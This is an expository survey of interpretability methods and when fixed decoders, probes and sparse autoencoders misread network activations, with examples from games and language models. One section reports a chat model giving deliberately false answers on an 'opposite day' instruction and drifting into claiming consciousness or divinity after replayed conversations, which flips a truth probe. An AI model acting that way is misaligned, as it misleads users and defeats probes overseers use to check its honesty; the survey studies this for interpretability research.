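In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to predict the board in Conway's Game of Life several steps ahead. The board is a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The network's encoder turned the starting board into activations, a recurrent module updated them a fixed number of times, and a decoder turned the final activations into a board.

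During training, the researchers scored only the final board. They then applied the network's own decoder to the activations after each intermediate update. If the network simulates the game step by step and keeps every board in the same format, the decoder should output the intermediate boards.

To score the results, they rounded each decoded cell to alive or dead and counted a decoded board as a match if at least 95% of its cells agreed with some intermediate board. The first match with an intermediate board earned one point, and each repeated match earned half a point. They divided the total by the number of intermediate updates or intermediate boards, whichever was smaller. With three game steps and three updates, there are two intermediate boards and two intermediate updates. Two decoded boards that match different intermediate boards score (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and two that match the same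 one score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

| Game steps and updates | Reconstruction training | Same weights at every update | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.93 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.56 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0.40 |

In reconstruction training, the encoder and decoder also learned to reproduce the starting board with no updates in between. The decoder then had to decode both the first and last activations, so they had to share a format. If every update also uses the same weights, the simplest solution is for each update to perform one game step in that format. Without reconstruction training, the encoder and decoder can use different formats, and the change between them can happen at any point in the updates.

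A third change to the training helped when the format had drifted. The researchers froze the rest of the network and, without using the correct boards, trained the decoder to produce outputs that a second network couldn't distinguish from real boards. This raised the score from 0.15 to 0.71 with three game steps but only two updates, and from 0.11 to 0.40 in networks with different weights at each update. It didn't help networks that had no reconstruction training. The scores in the table are slightly inflated because the researchers kept each network's better result, with or without this extra training, and identifying the better result requires the true boards.

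The decoded second board also became accurate about 5,500 training steps before the decoded fourth board, and the third did so about 2,800 steps before the fourth. The network was trained to predict only the fourth board. This order fits a step-by-step simulation, but Wichers and colleagues did not test whether changing an intermediate board would change the final one.

### A null result in chess

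Wichers and colleagues tried the approach on a larger network trained on chess and found no sign of planning. The network may not plan, or it may represent future moves in a form that a board decoder can't read.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) present good evidence of look-ahead in another chess network, the one that selects moves in the strong engine Leela Chess Zero. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They ran it without the engine's usual search on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

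In these puzzles, the first move is good because of what the player can do after the opponent's reply. To test whether Leela uses that follow-up move, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activity from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

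They also found an attention head that carries information from the follow-up move's target square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe that compares pairs of squares identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

This information concerns a move and is stored on particular squares, so a decoder that expects a complete future board could miss it entirely. Leela's look-ahead shows why the null result from Wichers and colleagues is weak evidence that the network they tested didn't plan, though it doesn't prove that the network did.

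A null result from a fixed decoder is more informative if the decoder can recover something else at the same site. For example, a chess network still has to represent the current position in its middle layers. If a board decoder can't recover that position there, its failure to recover a future one isn't evidence about whether the network plans.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Language models have a decoder of their own, the final step that converts activations into token scores. In 2020, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying it to earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. For the residual stream hₗ after layer ℓ, the scores are

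zₗ = U·N(hₗ)

where N is the model's final normalisation and U is the matrix that produces the token scores. This gives the same result as removing every later layer, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The study of addition in GPT-NeoX-20B used this decoder.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela. To decode a layer, they set the output of all later modules to zero but kept the later normalisations, because Leela normalises its activations after every module. They then had the versions that stopped at different layers play each other. The Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

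The moves decoded from middle layers followed recognisable patterns, such as capturing pieces or giving check, so the output decoder extracts some meaningful information there. But the rating after layer 10 may be low either because Leela hasn't selected a move yet or because it already has useful information in a format that the output decoder can't read. Leela does have some information at that layer that this decoder doesn't show, since Jenner and colleagues found that the follow-up move matters there, and the output decoder only scores the current move.

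Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output didn't. The fifteen layers often give different moves, so a few correct answers could be luck. The researchers therefore repeated the patching and probing experiments on these puzzles and found that look-ahead still worked. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. In this case a fixed decoder pointed to a real feature of the computation, but confirming that required other methods.

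The logit lens is less reliable on some language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on an example text, and that it also failed on the BLOOM model. The tuned lens adds a learned matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ for each layer:

zₗ = U·N(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts the maps so that the decoded token probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final ones. With them, early layers of GPT-Neo also gave sensible predictions.

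The large improvement from a linear map shows that the early layers contain relevant information in a different format from the last layer, but it doesn't show that they contain the prediction. Suppose the activation for the word "New" holds only the identity of the word. The map can learn from its training texts that "York" often follows, and the tuned lens will then predict "York" before the model has done anything to find the next word. The tuned lens is a retrained decoder whose labels are the model's final outputs. The tuned lens paper shows that the features with the most influence on the lens's output also influence the model, which makes it less likely that the lens relies on information the model ignores.

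### How fast the encoding turns

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured how the encoding changes in 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters. Across the five successful training runs, the directions for a set of concepts turned by about 29° from each layer to the next.

A fixed decoder still works fairly well across a single layer, since cos 29° is 0.87. But suppose the turns continued in one plane, at 29° per layer, and the network left a value of 10 unchanged. A decoder fitted at the first layer would then return 10, 8.7, 5.3, 0.5 and −4.4 at successive layers. A researcher might conclude that the network had gradually erased the value and then reversed its sign. In a space with 768 dimensions, the turns needn't stay in one plane, so the actual decoded values could differ from these, but they would still be wrong.

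The concepts' directions rotated together from layer to layer. Oskin fitted one rotation per layer to the activations of ordinary text, without using the concepts, and it predicted the concepts' directions in the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming that the directions had not changed.

However, a rotation doesn't explain how the final prediction appears. Over the last four layers, the best rotation accounted for only 38% of the change in the residual stream, and most of the final activity was newly added. Under the logit lens, the predicted token ranked first and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, and in 39% of cases only at the last layer. The logit lens therefore recovers little from the middle layers partly because the residual stream doesn't yet contain the answer in any format.

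### Forcing every layer into one encoding

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tried to keep the encoding from turning by placing a learned orthogonal transform (a rotation or reflection) after every layer and training it to cancel that layer's turn. The measured rotation increased instead, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, became about ten times worse.

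He interprets this as a sign that the geometry is "load-bearing rather than incidental." His earlier paper offers a reason. Attention averages vectors from several tokens, and if those vectors already lay along the output directions, averaging would mix the predictions for different positions. Oskin tested this by rotating the vectors 10° towards the output directions before attention averaged them. This did 64 times as much damage as rotating them 10° in a random direction. When each token kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the two rotations did about equal damage.

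This is good evidence that a model benefits from keeping intermediate results away from the output directions. But it doesn't explain why the encoding changes direction from layer to layer, because any fixed set of directions away from the output would protect the predictions equally well.

The tenfold increase in perplexity may also reflect a training problem. The next layer's weights could compensate for almost any rotation placed before it, so the transforms by themselves hardly limit what the model can compute. In the earlier paper, models with a single, simple fixed rotation halfway through the network trained successfully in all nine runs and performed as well as ordinary models. Only five of nine runs without the rotation succeeded.

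A direct penalty had a different drawback. Oskin trained models to make every layer's decoded output point in the same direction as the final output. The angle between them fell to about 13°, and the usable models performed almost normally. But the models achieved this with MLPs that added 9,103 to the answer's score and attention that subtracted 8,113. In an ordinary model, the MLPs added 255. The logit lens would show the answer throughout such a penalized model, although the model reaches it in a more convoluted way.

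The middle layers can share a set of axes without such damage. Oskin chose random axes before training and rewarded the layers in the first phase of the computation for keeping their activity along different axes uncorrelated. The models adopted these axes and performed as well as before. Sharing axes doesn't guarantee a stable encoding, though, since a variable could still move from one axis to another.

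A common format can improve a model's predictions. *SOLO* (2026) describes language models whose layers learn in separate groups, each through a copy of the same output decoder. In a small eight-layer model, giving each group its own randomly rotated version of the decoder raised perplexity by 13.3, from 76.2. The increase was 7.4 when each group had two extra blocks before its decoder, which could learn part of the translation between formats. These groups have to build on each other's activations without training together, so they have more to gain from a common format than the layers of an ordinary model.

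### Image tokens that resemble later layers

The right decoder can also differ between tokens in the same layer. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) asked whether the image tokens a language model receives resemble words inside the model.

The LatentLens paper compares three methods for describing image tokens. One finds the model's input embeddings that are most similar to the token's activation, and another is the logit lens. The third, LatentLens, is the paper's own method. It first runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the activations of their words at eight layers. It then describes an image token by the stored words whose activations are most similar to the token's, regardless of which layer they come from.

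An image token passed if GPT-5 judged that at least one of its top five words matched something in or around the patch, was related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. Across 15 models, 68% of image tokens passed with LatentLens, 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with those of human raters. The criterion is generous, but it was the same for all three methods, so their pass rates can still be compared.

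Image tokens at the input usually best matched text from the middle layers of the language model, often layer 8 or 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". In one model combining Qwen2-7B with the SigLIP image encoder, image tokens at every layer most resembled text at layer 16. Image tokens and words in the same layer can therefore have different formats, so fitting a separate decoder to text at each layer doesn't ensure that it can read image tokens there.

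The tuned lens didn't help either, probably in part because it predicts the next token, whereas the researcher wants to know what the current one contains. For a patch showing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato".

The low scores of the older methods were therefore weak evidence that the tokens have no meaning that can be put into words. But Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions predict what the models do with the tokens. A vector can resemble a word's activation but affect later layers differently.

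### Following a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. Of the networks in this section, this one comes closest to meeting the stability assumption without being specially trained to. It has three convolutional layers and runs through them three times with the same weights before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one value for every square of the puzzle.

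The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that hold the plan. Many of these each represent a single direction, such as moving a box right, and are active on the squares where that move begins in the plan. A planned path therefore appears as a chain of active squares.

Editing the channels for box movements made the network take a chosen alternative move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits based on earlier linear probes. Erasing what all 59 plan channels had stored over time reduced the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

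The researchers then examined the kernels, the small grids of weights that connect neighbouring squares, to learn how the plan grows. One type of kernel extends a path by a square in the same direction. For example, an active "right" channel on one square activates the same channel on the square to its right. Another type activates a channel for a different direction, which creates a turn. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative signals stop them at walls and other obstacles. The same kernels spread negative activity along a blocked path, which removes that path from the plan.

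When two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect "down" with "right", two equally good paths stayed active instead of one. This explanation therefore rests on the weights and interventions as well as the decoded plan.

Even in this network, the plan moves between channels. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, the network keeps the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. A researcher who decoded only the short-term channel would think the network had just chosen a move that it had planned well in advance. Each layer also has its own plan channels, so a decoder for one layer doesn't work on another.

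Shared weights make the encoding more likely to stay the same over time. A kernel that extends a path to the right does so on every pass, so if its channel came to represent something else, the network would extend the wrong path. But shared weights don't guarantee a stable encoding. A recurrent network could rotate its activations by 90° at every step with the same weights, and a fixed decoder would then return x, 0, −x and 0 over four steps for an unchanged x. The Game of Life networks with shared weights still scored poorly without reconstruction training, and the Sokoban network moves its plan between channels while its weights stay the same. In most transformers, every layer has its own weights, so even this constraint is missing.

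### Repairing the decoder

If a fixed decoder fails, a researcher can use a different decoder at each layer or translate the activations from one layer to another. The difficulty is to correct for a change of format without also undoing the operation. Suppose again that layer 1 holds x along one direction and layer 2 holds 2x along a direction perpendicular to it. The table shows what an ideal version of each method would return at layer 2:

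| Method | Value at layer 2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed decoder from layer 1 | 0 |
| New decoder trained on x | x |
| Unrestricted linear map back to layer 1 | x |
| Rotation back to layer 1 | 2x |
| Dictionary with one coefficient for both layers | x |

A table of typical activations for each layer depends on its labels, as the new decoder does. Oskin built such a table by placing each token at the same position in many texts and averaging the activations. He used it to compare what one component writes with what a later component reads. The correlation was −0.02 when he scored the first through the output decoder and the second through its own layer's table, and 0.28 when he used the table for both. He writes that "a null produced by the wrong frame looks exactly like a null." But the table labels activations by the token that caused them, so if a layer replaced every number with its double, the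 table would list the activations for four under "two".

A researcher can fit a map between layers to the full activations, without labels for x. If the map can be any linear function, it will fit the doubling as well as the change of direction, and applying it will remove both. A rotation can't change lengths, so the doubling remains visible. Oskin's result suggests that one rotation per layer captures much of the change, at least in small models and between neighbouring layers.

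A fitted rotation can also hide a computation. If a network encodes the numbers from 0 to 11 on a circle and always adds 3, it turns every number by 90°. A rotation fitted to those inputs would undo the turn and hide the addition. This wouldn't happen if the network added a different number each time, since no single rotation could undo all the additions.

Dictionaries shared across layers don't avoid the problem either. One kind, often called a crosscoder, describes the activations of all layers with the same sparse coefficients but gives each feature i its own direction d in every layer:

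hₗ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ·dᵢ,ₗ

Using the same coefficient zᵢ at every layer, with a separate direction vector for each layer, helps a dictionary recognise the same feature in different formats. But if the network doubles x, the dictionary can represent this by making the direction vector at layer 2 twice as long, which leaves zᵢ unchanged. A dictionary that keeps the directions fixed and lets the coefficients vary has the same weakness as a fixed decoder.

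The most promising solution is to fit a rotation on inputs where the variable should stay the same across layers, then test it by patching. For example, a researcher could take the pattern for a count of 40 at layer 5, apply the rotation, and insert the result at layer 10 in place of the pattern for another count. If the line break moves to where a count of 40 would put it, later layers use the rotated pattern as a count of 40. If the line break doesn't move, either the rotation is wrong or the network has finished using the count by layer 10. The test also assumes that a rotation fitted on one set of inputs is right for another.

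## Whether an encoding keeps its meaning across contexts

A decoder can fail at the very layer where a researcher fitted it, if the context changes. Suppose a decoder for x works well on short questions, and the researcher then applies it at the same layer in the middle of a long conversation. The researcher expects 5, but the decoder returns −5. There are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What the network holds | What later layers do |
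|---|---|---|
| The value changed | −5, in the old format | Act as if x were −5 |
| The encoding changed | 5, in the opposite direction | Act as if x were 5 |
| The researcher named the wrong variable | y, which equals x in short questions and −x in the conversation | Act on y |

The decoder receives the same activation in all three cases, so its output is the same in each. A wrong name is the hardest to notice because x and y are equal on every input the researcher used to fit and test the decoder.

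### Black or white, mine or yours

Networks that play the board game Othello provide a clear example of an encoding being given the wrong name. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. To test whether it kept track of the board, they fitted probes that classified every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than their 27–29% error rate on an untrained network. Probes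 with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer:

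| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Let m be 1 for the mover's own discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let s be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then s·m, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the network stores m along a direction u, a colour decoder that reads u is right on black's turns and wrong on white's. These cancel out over a whole game, so a linear probe can do little more than tell occupied squares from empty ones. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identifies these and assigns colours to the rest at random would be right about 75% of the time, as Nanda and colleagues observed. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying m by s, provided that the network also encodes whose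 turn it is.

Someone who fitted a colour decoder on black's turns and applied it throughout a game would have seen the encoding reverse at every move. The activations can be described that way, but describing them in terms of "mine" and "yours" requires only one encoding, and the rules for legal moves are the same for both players in those terms. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the mover's own moves or only to the opponent's.

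Their interventions also support the new labels. In 1,000 test positions, they changed one square by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position after they changed a disc's owner, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. After they erased a disc, it averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

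*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the probing on the published network. With black and white as labels, a nonlinear probe reached 89.2% and a linear one 74.5%. With the relative labels, they reached 98.5% and 98.6% respectively. The paper also tested whether a record of who last played on each square, and how long ago, could explain the result without tracking captures. The linear probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

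*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that earlier research found the same pattern in language models trained on chess. Those researchers read the activations only where white was about to move, to keep the labels consistent. At those points "white" and "mine" are the same variable, so a colour probe fitted and tested only there would look stable, but its predictions would reverse on black's turns.

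Even when a variable is named correctly, the network may depend on it more in some contexts than in others. From about the thirtieth move of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often decode the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network may also use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board encoding still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors.

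### A direction for truth that reverses

The rules of Othello suggest which variables to try decoding, but researchers have less guidance when they look for something like truth in a language model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues searched for a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026).

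The yes/no questions covered basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and the model itself, such as "Are you a large language model?" A language model wrote the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. "Yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word.

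The researchers gave Gemma each question with both possible answers and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This let them see how the model represents an answer it would not have chosen. On 90% of the questions, they fitted a regularised logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is true. Its score φ(q, a) for question q and answer a is the weighted sum before conversion to a probability. They summarised the scores with a margin:

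margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum is over the questions, where a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ is the false one. A question adds 5 to the margin if its true answer scores 3 and its false answer scores −2, and it adds −5 if the scores are swapped. Lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin, which is useful because all answers drifted somewhat towards "false" in one of the tested conversations.

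#### Opposite day

In a preliminary test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, then gave two examples of false answers. The instruction alone made the probe much worse at separating true from false answers to new questions. After the examples, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B, although less cleanly.

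Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction had been wrongly labeled as representing truth. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so the true answer is normally also the one the model is supposed to give. In the opposite-day case the two answers differ, and the direction matched the one the model was supposed to give.

They therefore refitted the probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, labeling both kinds with the actual truth. A probe that followed the expected answer would now be wrong on the opposite-day half, so the regression had to find a direction that worked in both contexts.

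#### Two conversations

The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, as though they were its own. In one, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At different points, they tested both the generic questions and questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

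For generic questions, the margin stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic, it became negative in both conversations, so the refitted probe now scored the false answers as true. Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives the percentage that were correct:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
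| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The chakras conversation is stronger evidence because its questions have less ambiguous answers than questions about a model's consciousness, where the correct answers are open to dispute.

The margin reversed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible, so replaying someone else's words was not the cause. The reversal appeared as soon as truth became reliably decodable, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

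They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels by requiring consistent results on yes/no questions. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly when there was no conversation. After a conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions.

### True for whom?

A change of encoding alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. If Gemma had just begun to store truth in the opposite direction, the probe should have failed on generic questions too, unless the encoding changed for one topic only. Gemma should also have kept giving correct answers.

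The remaining explanations are that the encoded value changed or that the encoding was given the wrong name. Lampinen and colleagues consider their results consistent with role play, in which the direction tracks what is true for the character the model is currently playing. The best evidence comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma alternated between the two sides. A lasting change in what the model holds true would not reverse with each change of speaker.

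The researchers also extended the chakras conversation by one exchange, in which the user says the conversation was an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin for questions about chakras rose substantially but stayed below zero. Stories had much less effect than conversations. The margin hardly moved after the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious.

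Role play would also explain why the refitted probe worked on opposite day but failed on the conversations. On opposite day, the character knows the truth and says the opposite, so what is true for the character is still actually true. The refit could separate truth from the expected answer, but it included no examples of a character who is sincerely wrong.

The evidence for this reading is limited. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and asking a question may itself change the role the model plays. The stories also differed from the conversations in more than the model's role, since each story was over by the time the questions came. No one has explained how the model changes the direction's value from one speaker to the next.

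They also could not test whether the direction influences Gemma's answers, because they read it after Gemma had answered. For a separate steering experiment, they fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the true answer was "yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, its effect on questions about consciousness was about the same as without a conversation. The added vector was the same in every context, so the rest of the model must have responded to it differently after the chakras conversation.

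### The same encoding with a different effect

A small change Δh in the hidden units changes an output score by approximately

Σ rₖ·Δhₖ

where rₖ is the sensitivity of the output to unit k. Suppose a variable raises two units by 1 each. With sensitivities of 3 and −2, the output rises by 1. With sensitivities of 2 and −3, it falls by 1. A decoder that reads the two units returns the same value both times.

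*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) reports changes of this kind in small language and vision models. The language task gives two people attributes, such as colours, and asks about one of them. To look for an encoding of whether both people have the same attribute, Shu divided the hidden units at one layer into four separate blocks and fitted a direction in each, using questions about one of the two people. In every block of both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the direction perfectly separated "same" from "different" within pairs of new names, on questions about the other person, so the relation could be decoded from any of the four blocks.

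Shu then inserted the same relation vector into prompts with two kinds of presentation, Direct and Alias. The table shows the vector's average effect on the difference between the scores of two possible answers, in thousandths of a logit (the unit of the model's raw scores). The sign takes into account the two people's attributes and which person the prompt asks about.

| Model | Possible answers | Direct | Alias |
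|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Red or blue | +6.540 | −1.756 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Orange or purple | +6.263 | −3.513 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Red or blue | +2.368 | +2.214 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Orange or purple | +2.321 | +0.117 |

In Qwen2.5, the presentation reversed the effect, though the model still chose correctly between red and blue in 81.7% of Alias prompts. In Llama-3.2, the effect never clearly reversed, although it almost disappeared in one case.

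These effects are tiny. A change of 0.00654 logits would raise a probability of 50% to about 50.16%. The experiment used 52 pairs of names. The two presentations also differed in wording, length and the position of the question, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the reversal. The work is a single-author preprint, and other groups would need to repeat it before it could support strong conclusions.

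The vision experiment avoids the problem with the prompts because it compares two outputs of the same run. Shu blended a faint texture into the background of bird photographs and measured how much this affected two comparisons between classes in a vision transformer. Shu had used other images to select two groups of 384 MLP units, each of which seemed to counteract the background's effect on one comparison. Weakening a group's response to the texture by 10% changed the size of the background's effect as follows, in hundred-thousandths of a logit:

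| Weakened units | American coot or brambling | Black swan or ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Group B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

A positive number means that the background mattered more once the group was weaker. Group A therefore counteracted the background in the first comparison and reinforced it in the second, while group B did the reverse. Both comparisons used the same activity, so a change in encoding can't explain the reversal. These are averages over 264 images, of which only 97 individually showed group A's pattern and 115 showed group B's. The effects are even smaller than those in the language models.

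Even if a network encodes its variables the same way in every context, an operation identified in one context may not carry over to another, because later layers can use the same variables differently. Suppose a network always stores x = 3 and y = 5 in the same way, but the next layer computes y + x in one context and y − x in another. Decoders applied before that layer return 3 and 5 in both contexts. If a researcher established that the network adds in the first context, and checked only that the decoders still worked in the second, they would expect 8 where the network gets 2. They would have to decode the result in the second context too, or raise x there and see whether the result rises or falls, to find the mistake.

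### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

Once researchers name a sparse autoencoder feature, they use that name wherever the feature is active. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this assumes the feature's meaning stays constant throughout a text. In *Priors in Time* (2025), Lubana, Rager and colleagues identify a second assumption, about how features occur over time.

Summed over the tokens t of a text, the quantity that training minimises is

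Σₜ [‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)]

where xₜ is the activation, zₜ the coefficients, D the feature directions and R the sparsity penalty. In Bayesian terms, minimising this sum means finding the most probable coefficients under a prior, which states how probable they were before anyone saw the activations. The penalty corresponds to the prior

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The prior is a product with one identical factor per token, so it models the coefficients at different tokens as independent and identically distributed. Under this prior, knowing which features are active at one token doesn't help predict which are active at the next, and the number of active features has the same distribution at the 500th token as at the fifth.

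Lubana and colleagues found neither property in the activations of two language models. The number of dimensions along which activations vary grew steadily with position in the text. The correlation between activations at different tokens also depended on position. The researchers could reconstruct up to 80% of the variance at a token from the 500 tokens before it.

They also prove that if an autoencoder can use no more features than the activations have local dimensions, it must represent some neighbouring points with different sets of features. A variable that changes smoothly can then look like a series of separate features switching on and off. Someone tracing a computation might mistake a change in the variable's value for a switch to a different variable.

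The prior only discourages correlated features, however, and an autoencoder can still learn them if they reconstruct the activations better. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the assumption matters in practice.

#### Separating the predictable from the new

The alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ ≈ D·pₜ + D·nₜ

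An attention module computes the predictable part pₜ from earlier tokens, using the current token as its query. A sparse autoencoder then encodes what remains as the new part nₜ. Only the new part has to be sparse, and only its coefficients are assumed to be independent over time.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard autoencoders, explaining 73–79% of the variance compared with 72–79%. To see what each code captured, the researchers divided the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured how similar each code was to both, on a scale from 0 to 1:

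| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The predictable part also followed larger units of text. In 50 artificial stories with clear event boundaries, its codes were much more similar within an event than across events, whereas the other codes generally showed little similarity between tokens. In conversations, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, grouping tokens by their predictable codes gave the correct reading, while grouping them by standard autoencoder codes gave the misleading one.

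Some of this follows from the design, because a code that attention assembles from earlier tokens will tend to change slowly, whatever the model does with the information. The researchers got better evidence from an intervention. They gave the model a long random walk through a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the prompt. They then replaced the last token's code with that of another node. Replacing the predictable part changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph implied for four of the nine nodes. Replacing the other codes did not produce the implied change for any node.

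Lubana and colleagues present the method as an example that others should improve on. Training was sometimes unstable on Llama, and in a deep layer of that model the predictable part no longer dominated. The method uses the same directions D at every token. It drops the assumption that features occur independently over time but still assumes that each direction has one meaning, so it wouldn't by itself detect a truth direction that reverses during a conversation.

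### Checking a decoder before relying on it

A researcher can guard against mislabeling the variable a decoder reads by fitting the decoder on varied contexts, including some where that variable differs from others that usually match it. A few opposite-day prompts distinguished truth from the expected answer, which a million more short factual questions would not have done. To cover role play, the researcher also needs examples with characters who lie and characters who are mistaken.

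It also helps to leave whole kinds of context out of the fit and test the decoder on them. After being refitted on data that included opposite day, the truth probe worked there but failed in role play, which the data did not include. If no linear decoder works across all the contexts, the network may not encode the variable the same way in each, or the researcher may still have the wrong variable. The Othello-GPT result is a reason to try other labels before turning to a more flexible decoder.

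Researchers should test a decoder in each context where they plan to rely on it, using questions on the same topic with known answers. General knowledge questions are not enough, because after the chakras conversation Gemma still answered 95% of them correctly, and the probe still read them correctly but misread the questions about chakras.

If the decoder fails the test, retraining it in the new context will often restore its accuracy but won't show why it failed. The patching test for an encoding carried between layers can help find the reason. For example, researchers can fit an encoding of the character count on prose, then use it to insert a count while the model processes computer code. If the line break moves as predicted, later layers still use the old encoding, so the decoder's wrong reading suggests that the value has changed or that the encoded quantity was misnamed. If the line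 break doesn't move as predicted, the encoding may have changed, or the model may not use the count in code.
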